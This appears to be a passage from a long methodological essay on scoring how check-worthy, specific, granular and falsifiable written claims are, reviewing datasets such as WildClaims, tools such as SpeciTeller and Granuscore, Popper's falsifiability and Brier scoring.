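The prompted models scored between 48% and 79%, and the wording of the instructions made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 59% with a short prompt and 75% with a longer, step-by-step one, while GPT-4.1 fell from 73% to 65% with the longer prompt. These models are now old, so the results don't show how well current models would do.

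The finetuned models also had an advantage that has little to do with judging importance. All the formal texts labelled as not check-worthy are sentences from Wikipedia, which Hyben and colleagues included because they considered Wikipedia common knowledge. The formal check-worthy texts come from fact-checking collections. A finetuned model could therefore do well by learning to distinguish encyclopaedia prose from the kind of claim that fact-checkers write about. A prompted model could not learn from the labels that Wikipedia sentences were always classed as not check-worthy.

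This labelling is particularly unsuitable for measuring accountability. A Wikipedia sentence that gives the date of a treaty and cites a source is easy to check, yet it has the same label in the dataset as "Chocolate ice cream is the best flavor."

Hyben and colleagues designed six prompts. One of them turns the definition into nine questions, which the model must answer with "yes" or "no". In shortened form, they are:

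1. Does the claim have significant implications for public policy, safety, health or well-being?
2. Is it controversial?
3. Could it affect many people, or influence opinions, decisions or behaviour?
4. Does it come from an influential source?
5. Is it purely subjective?
6. Is it trivial?
7. Is it common knowledge?
8. Does it concern an insignificant person, organisation or other named entity?
9. Does it lack public significance, impact on many people or potential harm to society?

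Under the model, a claim is check-worthy only if the answer is "yes" to at least one of questions 1 to 4 and "no" to all of questions 5 to 9. A harmful claim about an obscure company could therefore be rejected because of question 8 alone. None of the questions is about whether evidence could settle the claim, although question 5 excludes pure opinion.

The scores for prompted models come from two of the other prompts. The shorter one defines a check-worthy sentence as one containing a verifiable factual claim that could be harmful. The longer one has ten steps and counts emotive language, a sensational tone and a lack of credible sources as reasons to check a claim. Those are sensible warning signs for a fact-checker, but under this prompt a calm tone and a named source make a sentence less check-worthy, whereas a score for accountable writing should reward them.

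The longer prompt's final rule is also flawed, because a "yes" at any of several steps is enough to accept the text. The first of these steps is to look for statements that a fact-checker could verify or debunk, so a model that followed the rule literally would accept every checkable claim, however trivial.

### WildClaims

A model's estimate of how much of a text is check-worthy can also vary widely with its instructions. *WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,000 real English conversations between people and ChatGPT, excluding those about mathematics or programming. Only about a third of the users' messages explicitly asked for information, but the chatbot also made factual claims while doing other tasks. When one user asked for a fake lawsuit for two dollars, it cited an Ontario "Torture Act" that does not exist.

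Joko and colleagues extracted 121,905 claims from the chatbot's replies using two methods, one of which found 31,108 claims and the other 90,797. They then applied two check-worthiness classifiers to every claim. One used a simple prompt based on ClaimBuster's early labelling work, and the other used prompts developed by Majer and Šnajder. Both ran on GPT-4.1, so the differences between them came mainly from the prompts.

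Two of the researchers also labelled 100 claims from each set, and a third settled their disagreements. The last row of the table is calculated from the shares of claims accepted by each classifier, by both and by at least one.

| Measure | Set of 31,108 | Set of 90,797 |
|---|---|---|
| Share check-worthy: people, on 100 claims | 40% | 64% |
| Share check-worthy: ClaimBuster prompt | 68.9% | 91.3% |
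| Share check-worthy: Majer and Šnajder's prompts | 33.7% | 51.5% |
| Kappa: between the two people | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Kappa: ClaimBuster prompt and people | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Kappa: Majer and Šnajder's prompts and people | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Kappa: between the two classifiers | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The classifiers' labels agreed moderately at best with people's labels, and less with each other. The two classifiers gave the same label to about 63% of the claims in the smaller set and 59% in the larger one. But the looser classifier accepted at least 97% of the claims that the stricter one accepted. They seem to have ranked claims similarly by importance but applied different thresholds for how important a claim had to be. The people's threshold fell between the two.

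The share of conversations with at least one check-worthy claim also depended on the method, ranging from 32% to 76%. Joko and colleagues used the human labels and a deliberately pessimistic calculation to put the minimum at between 18% and 51%. Any report of how much of a text is check-worthy therefore needs to name the classifier, and two texts can be meaningfully compared only if the same classifier scored both. Rankings may be more dependable than shares, as they were for ClaimBuster.

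### Importance depends on the audience

Unlike checkability, check-worthiness depends on what readers already know and what they are worried about. Better instructions could make annotators more consistent, but the instructions would still have to specify which readers' interests count. Fact-checkers have good reason to consider differences between readers, but those differences cause problems for anyone judging the writing itself.

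Definitions of importance can diverge widely for medical claims. For *MEDFACT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model select claims from medical answers by popularity, public interest, impact and timeliness, then corrected its selection by hand. In one answer to a patient with gastritis, they kept the claim that drugs such as omeprazole reduce stomach acid and dropped the claim that a hot water bottle can relieve stomach pain, though both are checkable. MultiCW's seventh question might well have excluded the omeprazole claim because it is textbook knowledge, and the patient may have found the advice about the hot water bottle more useful.

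The bridge sentences make a similar test possible. A reports that an audit found 14 of 60 bridges in need of repair, and B says that they probably need repair before 2027. C calls the bridges' state "shocking", and D says that "some experts" think a number of them may need attention. Two more invented sentences help to separate importance from checkability:

- (E) "The hinge pin on the inspection hatch is 12 millimetres thick."
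- (F) "The council cancelled every bridge inspection last year to pay for the mayor's car."

E comes from an accurate repair manual, and F is a malicious, completely false rumour. The table shows plausible results of applying MultiCW's nine questions by hand, first for someone who lives in the town and then for someone in another country.

| Sentence | Checkable? | Check-worthy to a resident? | Check-worthy to a reader abroad? |
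|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Hardly | No | No |
| D | Hardly | Yes | No |
| E | Yes | No | No |
| F | Yes | Yes | No |

The reader abroad rejects everything because a small town's council is insignificant to most people in the world. If F spread on social media and caused protests, that reader might want it checked, even though its wording would be the same.

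D passes for the resident because it concerns public safety and appeals to experts. The questions do not require the experts or bridges to be named. C fails because it is an opinion, but it could well pass under MultiCW's ten-step prompt, since it is emotive, cites no source and concerns the public. So even for vague sentences, the result depends on which prompt is used.

E fails for both readers, even though anyone with the hatch and a pair of callipers could check it. It may be the most important sentence in the manual for a mechanic ordering a replacement pin, but the nine questions exclude it because they are about "many people" and "society", and few people will need that pin.

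A document score based on check-worthiness would therefore rank a precise repair manual below a page of inflammatory rumours. Using that score to select training text for a language model would favour the rumours and discard the manual. Other exact writing, such as laboratory notes, local planning documents and histories of minor towns, would face the same problem, because most of it is for small audiences.

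### What importance is good for

Ignoring importance altogether also has a drawback, because a writer can be exact about trivia and vague about everything else. Suppose a company's annual report gives the date of every board meeting and the number of employees who ran a charity marathon, but on workplace safety the company says only that it "remains a priority". The report would score well on a count of checkable claims, though a reader concerned about accidents would learn nothing about them. If the aim is to find claims that writers should answer for, the missing accident figures matter far more than the number of marathon runners.

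The same reasoning justifies a fact-checker who chooses to check F over E. F accuses identifiable people of endangering the public, so its author ought to produce evidence. But the fact that F is worth checking is a reason to question the author and should not count in the text's favour. A scorer could use importance to decide which claims to examine without awarding points for importance.

The most useful part of check-worthiness for this purpose is the distinction between factual and non-factual sentences. Arslan and colleagues suggest merging ClaimBuster's two factual groups for anyone who wants to find factual claims regardless of importance. In their data, this would keep 2,328 "unimportant" sentences, about 30% of the factual sentences. A sentence in the merged group could still be too vague to check, so annotators would need to judge specificity separately.

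The question of harm is also useful if annotators ask whether the text's intended readers, relying on it, would make a worse decision if the claim were false. A wrong pin size would matter to a mechanic, and a wrong accident rate to an employee or investor. Annotators would still have to consider an audience, but the text usually makes clear who that is, and the answer doesn't change with the news.

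Excluding common knowledge from check-worthy claims makes sense within limits. An author risks little by writing that the Earth orbits the Sun, and a text could score well just by including many such statements. But a fact should not count as common knowledge just because it appears in an encyclopaedia, since that would exclude most dates, measurements and well-established findings.

To plan their work, fact-checkers need to consider whether a claim is controversial, popular, timely, about famous people, emotively worded or suspected to be false. These criteria are of little use for judging whether an author has made a definite claim that others can test.

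Checkability and harm to the intended reader should have separate labels. In *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) review 175 papers and describe systems that first detect individual signs of credibility and then combine them. They argue that the individual signs are easier to interpret and can serve more than one purpose. With separate labels, a fact-checker could look for claims that have both, while someone assessing a repair manual could see that nearly all its claims are checkable.

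## Specificity and granularity

Specificity, the amount and exactness of detail in a sentence, is easy to confuse with granularity, which is how fine or coarse the sentence's terms for things are. Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Granuscore*, illustrate granularity with a sentence about where the skateboarder Tony Hawk was born. Their measure, also called Granuscore, gives finer wording a lower score:

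| Who was born | Where | Granuscore |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Hawk | San Diego | 29.32 |
| Tony Hawk | California | 40.34 |
| Tony Hawk | The United States | 54.77 |
| A skateboarder | The United States | 74.53 |
| A sportsman | The United States | 81.60 |

All five versions can describe the same birth. Only the terms for the person and the place change.

A writer can also add detail without making any term finer. "The skateboarder won the competition" becomes more specific if the writer adds "and set a new record", but the sentence still doesn't name the skateboarder or the competition. *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias, 2026) gives the example of replacing "software" with "nginx", a particular web server, which makes an instruction both finer and more specific. Explaining when to restart nginx makes the instruction more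 specific but no finer.

Granularity matters for accountability because writers can use a coarse term instead of a hedge. Someone who isn't sure where Hawk was born could write "probably San Diego" or "California". "California" commits the writer to less than "San Diego" would, but a count of hedging words would miss this. Ellinger and colleagues note that speakers often choose coarser descriptions when they are uncertain, which can be perfectly honest.

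### General and specific news sentences

To build a classifier for specificity, Louis and Nenkova (2011), in *Automatic identification of general and specific sentences by leveraging discourse annotations*, took labelled examples from *Wall Street Journal* articles in which linguists had already marked how neighbouring sentences were related. In about 1,400 pairs, the second sentence gave an instance of what the first described. They labelled the first sentence of each pair general and the second specific. For example, one pair calls the novelist Murakami "a publishing sensation in Japan" and then reports that one of his novels has sold more than four million copies.

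Their classifier chose the right label for 75.9% of these sentences, compared with 50% for guessing. Using names and numbers alone, it reached 68.6%. Its best accuracy was only 62% on another set of pairs, in which the second sentence described the same situation in more detail. This may be because the second sentence was more specific than the first but still fairly general.

Louis and Nenkova also asked people to label 586 news sentences as general or specific, with five people judging each one. The instructions described general sentences as broad statements and specific ones as containing details, and otherwise told people to use their intuition. At least four of the five agreed on 68% of the sentences, compared with about 38% expected from random labeling.

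All five judges called "By midnight, 119 mph winds were reported in Charleston" specific. Only three said the same of a sentence about farm communities in Mississippi that "still had only" 30 to 50 percent of normal moisture. Louis and Nenkova suggest that the vague phrase "still had only" may have influenced the other two. Without individual words as features, the classifier was right on about 95% of the sentences with full agreement, but on less than 80% of all the sentences. Many of the difficult sentences probably mixed general and specific wording, so forcing them into two classes lost information.

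*Improving the Annotation of Sentence Specificity* (Li, O'Daniel and colleagues, 2016) therefore used a scale from 0, the most specific, to 6, the most general. Annotators also wrote questions about what was missing from each sentence and recorded whether the surrounding text answered them. About a third of the questions were answered in the nearby text, a third in more distant text, and a third not at all. Because the article supplied about two thirds of the seemingly missing details, this is another reason to judge sentences with the whole document at hand.

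### SpeciTeller

*Fast and Accurate Prediction of Sentence Specificity* (Li and Nenkova, 2015) presents SpeciTeller, a tool that scores sentences from 0 (general) to 1 (specific). The University of Pennsylvania's page for the tool gives two examples about cheating in exams. A sentence beginning "Evidence of widespread cheating has surfaced in several states" scores 0.05, while one about California's education department suspecting adults of changing answers at 40 schools scores 0.90.

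SpeciTeller uses three kinds of features:

- **Surface features:** the number of words, the average word length, the number of connectives such as "because", and the proportions of numbers, capital letters, symbols and very common words.
- **Word properties:** how opinionated, familiar, easy to picture and rare the words are. The measure of rarity is log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in a large collection and n is the number that contain the word.
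- **Word meanings:** numerical representations that place words with similar uses close together.

Li and Nenkova trained one classifier on the first two kinds of features and another on the third, using 2,796 labelled sentences. The two classifiers then took turns labelling new sentences from news articles, each adding only its most confident labels to the other's training data. Accuracy stopped improving after they had added about 34,000 sentences. The classifiers labelled even a short sentence, "Shipments fell 0.7 percent in September", as specific.

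The final score is the average of the two classifiers' probabilities. Li and Nenkova tested the system on 885 sentences from Louis and Nenkova (2012), *A corpus of general and specific sentences from news*. It classified 81.6% of them correctly, compared with 77.4% for the earlier system and 54.6% for labeling every sentence specific.

A SpeciTeller score is the probability that a sentence belongs to the specific class, not the amount of detail it contains, so a sentence that is clearly but only moderately detailed can score close to 1.

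### Tweets and reviews

SpeciTeller was trained on news, and Lugini and Litman (2017), in *Predicting Specificity in Classroom Discussion*, point out that it depends heavily on its training data. Ko, Durrett and Li (2019), in *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction*, tested SpeciTeller on tweets, movie reviews and Yelp reviews. Up to nine people rated each sentence from 1 (very general) to 5 (very specific). Ko and colleagues excluded raters who agreed poorly with the others and kept only sentences with at least five remaining ratings.

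Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent the raters were, was between 0.68 and 0.70. It tends to rise with the number of raters, and it doesn't fall when one rater always scores a point higher than everyone else. The thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha therefore don't apply to these figures.

People placed most sentences near the middle of the scale, but SpeciTeller's scores for tweets piled up near 0 and 1. Ko and colleagues designed a neural network to correct this without needing any rated tweets or reviews for training. It learns from news labels and from large numbers of unlabelled sentences of the new kind. Two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher", score the same sentence after random changes such as deleted words. Training reduces the total penalty

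L = L_news + c₁(s − t)² + c₂(|σ_r − σ_p| + |μ_r − μ_p|)

L_news measures the student's errors on the labelled news sentences, and s and t are the student's and teacher's scores. The second term therefore penalizes changes in the network's score when a few words change. The teacher's settings are a running average of the student's, which makes them more stable. In the last term, μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted scores, and μ_r and σ_r are those of human ratings of news (0.417 and 0.227). Without this term, most predicted scores fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the weight of each part.

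The table shows the rank correlation of each method's scores with people's ratings. The simplest method just counts the words in the sentence.

| Text | Word count | SpeciTeller | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.445 | 0.553 | 0.676 |
| Movie reviews | 0.581 | 0.575 | 0.702 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.676 | 0.633 | 0.750 |

The new system did best on all three. SpeciTeller did worse than a word count on both kinds of review.

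Another solution is to train a model on rated examples of the right kind. For *Predicting and Analyzing Language Specificity in Social Media Posts* (2019), Gao, Zhong and colleagues collected specificity ratings for more than 7,000 tweets. Their model's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with the ratings.

Researchers can now also give a language model a written rubric for scoring specificity, but the rubric may mix specificity with other qualities. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses a single score from 1 to 5 for detail, context and clarity, including how easy the argument is to understand, so a vague argument in plain words might gain points for clarity. D'Antonio and colleagues used a narrower rubric that lists concrete details such as numbers, versions, commands and file paths. It contrasts "Restart the service" with an instruction that names the service,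 the command and the machine.

### How Granuscore works

Granuscore measures the terms in a sentence, not the total amount of detail. It works in six steps:

1. A program picks out the meaningful terms in the text, keeping phrases such as "San Diego" together.
2. A model turns each term into an embedding, which here is a point inside a ball. The model learned from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to particular, and it places general terms near the centre and particular ones further out.
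3. The program measures the point's distance from the centre, or origin. The ball uses hyperbolic geometry, which leaves plenty of room near the edge for the huge number of particular terms. In a ball of radius 1, a point at ordinary distance r from the centre has a hyperbolic distance of 2 artanh(r), which grows without limit as r approaches 1.
4. The program also compares the point with 999 "anchors", a fixed random selection of entries from the knowledge base Wikidata.
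5. A set of decision trees combines these measurements into a raw score. Ellinger and colleagues trained it on questions with several correct answers ordered from fine to coarse, such as a city, a state and a country.
6. The program converts the raw score to a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns. A term with a score of 29 is coarser than about 29% of them.

Granuscore scores a sentence by averaging the scores of its terms. On new questions, it ordered 89.0% of pairs correctly when both answers belonged to the same question, as with "San Diego" and "California". Accuracy was 83.8% when answers were compared across all questions, which can mean deciding whether "skateboarder" is coarser than "California". Distance from the origin alone gave 87.9% and 80.8%, so the anchors helped only a little. Counting words gave about 50%, no better than chance.

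These tests use answers that a language model wrote and people checked. Ellinger and colleagues did not compare Granuscore directly with people's ratings of granularity. Some descriptive details also change the score. In a sentence about fixing a bike, changing "a rusty wrench" to "a wrench" raised the score from 67.2 to 72.7, although the tool was a wrench in both versions.

For longer texts, Granuscore averages the sentence scores after dropping the coarsest 20%. Ellinger and colleagues tested this on 978 scientific papers, expecting introductions to use coarser terms than sections on related work. The scores matched that expectation in 68.7% of papers. They had chosen this averaging rule because it did best on the same comparison, out of more than 60 alternatives, so the figure probably overstates how well the rule works.

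Dropping the coarsest sentences is also risky when judging accountability. For example, it could remove an annual report's only statement about workplace safety, that it "remains a priority".

Finer-grained wording is not a sign of accuracy. When Ellinger and colleagues tested language models on 16,689 questions, wrong answers were slightly finer than correct ones, with average scores of 66.0 and 69.6 (lower is finer). The questions that models got wrong also tended to have finer correct answers, which suggests that those questions were harder.

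### Longer sentences seem more specific

Word count alone had rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.68 with people's specificity ratings of tweets and reviews, and 0.67 with those of news. Length predicts specificity so well that *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) still uses it as the baseline for comparison when estimating how specific instructions to language models are.

Some of this correlation is legitimate, because more detail usually takes more words. But a measure that relies on length also rewards padding. Sentence C from the bridge example could become "Our bridges are, as anyone who has driven over them lately will surely agree, in a shocking state." That is 18 words, three more than sentence A, which gives the date of the audit and the number of bridges needing repair.

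SpeciTeller's scores also rise with sentence length. Li and Nenkova found rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.77 in sentences from Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. But length was almost useless for separating the general from the specific sentences in Louis and Nenkova's original news pairs, with an accuracy of 54.0%. The link between length and specificity therefore depends on the text, so a length correction developed for reviews may not suit news.

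People distinguish detail from length. In *When More Words Say Less* (2026), 30 participants chose between descriptions of images, and they preferred the more specific ones when the descriptions were matched for length.

Ko and colleagues found a similar result when selecting training text for a chatbot. They made two training sets from a collection of film subtitles, each time removing about half of the question-and-answer pairs. For one set they removed the pairs with the shortest answers, and for the other they removed those with the answers their system rated most general. They trained a chatbot on each set and adjusted both to give replies of the same average length. Judges found the chatbot trained without the general answers more informative in 38.9% of comparisons and the other more informative in 29.0%, with the rest tied.

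Granularity also helps predict specificity beyond what length alone predicts. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in people's ratings each of Ellinger and colleagues' models explained (the explained deviance).

| Text | Length alone | Length and Granuscore |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 24% | 36% |
| Movie reviews | 38% | 46% |
| News | 45% | 55% |
| Yelp reviews | 52% | 56% |

Even with both, much of the variation in tweets and movie reviews remains unexplained. A sensible precaution is to compare sentences of similar length, or at least to report how well a word count performs on the same text.

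### Two predictors on technical documentation

D'Antonio and colleagues tested whether specificity scores mean the same thing in different kinds of text. They scored about 1.3 million sentences from Wikipedia and from the documentation of GitHub, Ansible (a tool for automating computer systems) and the programming language Python. They used two predictors, SpeciTeller and a later version of Ko and colleagues' code, which they adapted to each collection three times. The table gives the average scores and the rank correlation between the two predictors on the same sentences.

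| Text | SpeciTeller | Later version of Ko and colleagues' code | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.510 |
| Python | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.443 |
| GitHub | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.070 |
| Ansible | 0.43 | 0.37 | −0.066 |

The two predictors' specificity rankings of sentences in the GitHub and Ansible documentation were almost uncorrelated. Comparing whole collections, SpeciTeller rated Wikipedia far more specific than GitHub's documentation, while the other predictor rated Wikipedia slightly less specific.

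The later version of the code caused much of the problem. D'Antonio and colleagues could not get the original trained model, and the version they used did not reproduce the published results. Its scores had a correlation of 0.26 with people's ratings of movie reviews, compared with the published 0.70 and 0.58 from simply counting words. Its scores also varied widely between runs, averaging 0.42 for the Python documentation in one run and 0.07 in another.

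SpeciTeller had problems too. When the researchers removed web addresses, leftover formatting and similar material, its average score for GitHub fell from 0.50 to 0.34, while the Wikipedia average hardly changed. The filtering discarded more than half of the GitHub sentences, so those that remained may have differed in other ways. Differences in length explained only part of the gap between Wikipedia and the technical collections.

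People also found technical sentences difficult to rate. Three non-experts rated 40 sentences from GitHub and 40 from Ansible on a five-point scale. Agreement between pairs of raters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.07 to 0.49 for GitHub and from about 0.20 to 0.30 for Ansible. SpeciTeller's rank correlation with their combined ratings was 0.72 for GitHub and 0.48 for Ansible. These correlations may be too high for ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately included sentences with very high and very low SpeciTeller scores.

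D'Antonio and colleagues then tried using the scores to choose between revisions. They asked a language model to make each of 60 technical sentences more specific, less specific or about equally specific. The model produced three versions of each sentence without seeing any scores. SpeciTeller then picked the version whose score moved most in the requested direction, or changed least if the request was to keep specificity the same. One of the researchers judged every version without knowing its score or the request.

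When Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the revisions, SpeciTeller's choice matched the request 83.3% of the time, compared with 71.7% for always taking the first version. The 95% interval for the improvement was 1.7 to 21.7 percentage points. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the revisions, the figures were 56.7% and 51.7%, with a 95% interval of −6.7 to 16.7 points, so there may have been no improvement. The gain with Gemma came mostly from requests to add detail.

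These results give some support for using SpeciTeller to compare two versions of a sentence, or documents of the same kind. They don't support applying a single cut-off to a mixture of web pages, because one that suits encyclopaedia articles could discard most software manuals.

### Specific but uncheckable, general but checkable

Specificity helps with checking only if the details are ones that a checker can use. Two invented sentences show how far apart specificity and checkability can be:

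- (G) "The night before I turned seven, I lay under a blue quilt and counted eleven moths on the ceiling."
- (H) "No bridge failed."

G is specific, but nobody but its author is likely to have evidence about the moths. Some document scores count numbers or facts, so including G would still raise a document's score. H has only three words and gives no names or figures. But if it appears in a county's report on its 2024 bridge inspections, anyone with the inspection records can check it, and a single failed bridge would refute it.

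An exact figure can also make a claim seem easier to check than it is. Ko and colleagues give, as an example of a specific sentence, the claim that women spend an average of $4,000 on mascara over their lives. This is more specific than their general example, in which a brand is "very popular", but a checker would still need to know which women the average covers and who calculated it.

Promises by parties and companies have the same problem, since they can include plenty of detail but leave out what will happen and by when. D'Antonio and colleagues make the related point that the useful details in a manual depend on what the reader needs to do. Names, dates and sources usually help someone check a claim, but a detail like the colour of a quilt seldom does.

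The questions that Li, O'Daniel and colleagues collected from their annotators suggest a better way to score specificity for this purpose. An annotator could list the questions a checker would still have to ask, then look for the answers elsewhere in the document, instead of rating the overall amount of detail. For H, the questions would be "Which bridges?" and "When?", and the title of the county's report might answer both.

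## Falsifiability: what a claim rules out

The claim "No bridge failed" is falsifiable even though it lacks detail. In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) treated falsifiability as a matter of degree. He argued that a good theory rules out certain events, and that the more it rules out, the better it is.

Popper reached this view in Vienna in 1919 by comparing Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both men by a need to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Freud's theory could also explain both. Popper decided this was a weakness because no behaviour could count against either theory, although admirers saw it as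 a strength.

Einstein's theory, by contrast, predicted that stars close to the Sun would seem to move slightly away from it in photographs taken during an eclipse. Photographs showing no shift would have refuted it. Popper adds in a footnote that classical physics can account for about half the effect, so a shift of half the predicted size would also have counted against Einstein.

### Measuring what a claim excludes

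The more a statement says, the less likely it is to be true. Popper illustrates this with a weather forecast. Let a be "It will rain on Friday" and b be "It will be fine on Saturday". The combined forecast ab has at least as much content (Ct) as either part, and is at most as probable (p):

Ct(a) ≤ Ct(ab) ≥ Ct(b)

p(a) ≥ p(ab) ≤ p(b)

This suggests a way to measure a claim's content. Let p be the probability a reader assigned, before seeing the claim, to the outcomes it allows. The claim rules out outcomes with a total probability of 1 − p and carries −log₂ p bits of information. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that economic growth next year will be below 1%, a 50% chance that it will be lower than this year's, and a 2% chance that it will be between 0.4% and 0.6%.

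| Claim | Probability excluded | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Growth will be between 0.4% and 0.6% | 98% | 5.6 |
| Growth will be below 1% | 80% | 2.3 |
| Growth will slow | 50% | 1.0 |
| Growth may slow | almost 0% | almost 0 |

"Growth may slow" rules out only the view that a slowdown is impossible, which hardly anyone held. Whether or not growth slows, the author can defend the claim by pointing to the word "may".

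Both measures rank claims in the same order, but bits separate very exact claims better. Claims that exclude 99.9% and 98% of the probability look similar as percentages, but the first carries 10 bits and the second 5.6. Bits also add up when claims are independent. If the reader gives rain on Friday a probability of 0.3 and a fine Saturday 0.5, the forecasts carry 1.7 and 1.0 bits separately and 2.7 together.

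How much information a claim carries depends on what the reader expected. Someone who was already 95% sure that no bridge had failed learns only 0.07 bits from "No bridge failed". After an earthquake, the same reader might have thought that outcome only 10% likely, and would then learn 3.3 bits. Popper similarly argues that a successful prediction should count in a theory's favour only if we would have expected something else without the theory.

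Nobody has a list of readers' expectations, so a scorer would have to estimate them. It could ask a few people to guess the figures before they see the text, or use last year's figures as a rough guide. It would also have to judge separately whether a claim can be checked, since the sentence about eleven moths rules out every other number but can't be checked.

Even a checkable claim can survive contrary evidence. According to *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method*, an experiment always tests a group of theories together, and nobody can be certain of the observation that seems to refute them. Suppose a council writes that 14 bridges need repair and an independent engineer finds only 11. The council can reply that the engineer used a different standard. That reply would be much harder to make if the council had named its own standard in the text.

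### Why a numerical probability is an accountable hedge

"There is a 70% chance that growth will be below 1%" is a hedged claim, and no single outcome refutes it. Taken strictly, it forbids nothing. But it can still cost its author something, because anyone can score it once the growth figure comes out. The usual method is the Brier score:

Penalty = (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast that growth will be below 1% gets a penalty of 0.09 if it is and 0.49 if it isn't.

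This rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 100% would raise it to 0.30, and stating 50% to 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and states f has an expected penalty of q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which is lowest when f = q.

A series of forecasts can also be strong evidence against a forecaster. If someone makes ten independent forecasts at 70% and only three of the events happen, the average penalty is 0.37, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. If the forecaster's probabilities were right, a result this poor would happen only about 1% of the time.

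Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, checked whether the confidence of six language models, all since superseded, matched their accuracy. They asked each model whether particular scientific results would appear by a given month and how confident it was. They grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The average gap was between 16 and 31 percentage points, and all six models were overconfident, which a single wrong answer could not have shown.

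A probability also carries measurable information. For the reader who gave growth below 1% a chance of 20%, a forecast of 70% carries

0.7 log₂(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.8) ≈ 0.84 bits

if the forecast is well calibrated. That is less than the 2.3 bits of the flat prediction, but far more than "growth may slow".

Words such as "likely" don't make clear what a claim rules out, because people disagree about what they mean. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior American intelligence analyst, recalled a 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had worked on it what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

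Defining the words doesn't ensure that readers will understand them as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested how people interpreted phrases such as "very likely", which the panel defines numerically. People's interpretations differed from the definitions even when they could see them.

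The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, has long criticised pundits for relying on vague words such as "could". A pundit who says that a war "could" break out can take credit if it does and deny being wrong if it doesn't. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner argue that forecasters should give numbers and deadlines so that others can score their predictions. A count of hedges would treat "could" and "a 30% chance" alike, although only the second can be scored.

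### The cost of detail

Each added detail is another chance to be wrong. If a sentence contains ten independent details and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole sentence is right is about 60%. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper concludes that high probability cannot be one of the aims of science, because scientists want informative theories. That makes sense for a theory that other scientists will test, but someone who plans a journey around a list of closed bridges needs the list to be right.

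Most people want both accuracy and information, and will give up some of one for the other. Suppose two consultants estimate how many of 60 bridges need repair, and an audit then finds 14. One had said "between 10 and 13" and the other "between 0 and 60". Only the second was right, but the first was more useful. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that people often prefer a narrow estimate that just misses the truth to a very wide one that contains it. They describe the trade-off with a penalty:

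L = |t − m| / g + α ln g

Here t is the true value, m is the middle of the estimate, g is its width and α is the weight the reader gives to precision. The penalty is 0.83 + 1.10α for the narrow estimate and 0.27 + 4.09α for the wide one, so the narrow one has the lower penalty for any reader whose α is above about 0.19. A writer who wants to please such readers has a reason to be more exact than the evidence allows.

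Language models' answers gained detail faster than accuracy on one task set by Wu and colleagues. They described a scientific problem solved in a published paper and asked each model to propose a method. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 10. Between GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.4, the average score for technical detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while the score for matching the published method rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. This is weak evidence that the extra detail was wrong, since a different method might also have worked. The grader was also unreliable on single answers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's on a sample of 60. Still, scoring the answers only on detail would have shown a much larger improvement than comparing them with the published method.

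Anyone who rewards detail has to penalize false detail. If a scorer gives one point for each detail and never checks any of them, adding an invented detail always raises the score. If the scorer checks everything, gives one point for a true detail and subtracts nine for a false one, adding a detail raises the expected score only when the detail has more than a 90% chance of being true.

Scorers can rarely check every detail. If they check one in ten at random and give each unchecked detail one point, they must raise the penalty for a false detail from 9 points to 99 to keep the same 90% threshold. A document score that never checks facts doesn't penalize false details, so it is safer for describing texts whose authors didn't know about the score than for rewarding authors who do.

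### Claims that are hard to refute

Some claims sound definite but leave it unclear what would refute them. "Birds fly" is a generic, a generalisation without a word such as "all" or "most", and the existence of penguins, which can't fly, doesn't refute it. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025), in *MGEN*, point out that people accept "ravens are black" although albino ravens exist, and "ticks carry lyme disease" although few ticks do. A generic can therefore describe nearly all members of a group or only a small minority.

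Generics are common in the text that language models learn from. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues found more than 3 million in 23% of one training collection, counting only those that began a sentence with a plural noun. They averaged nearly 17 words, so many would score as fairly specific on a measure based on length. Apart from very common words such as "the", their most frequent word was "people".

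The search relied on a classifier, and two annotators checked a sample of 300 sentences from the wider dataset, which also includes sentences with words such as "most". They gave the same label to 82% of the sample, but chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement because 87% of all their labels were "generic".

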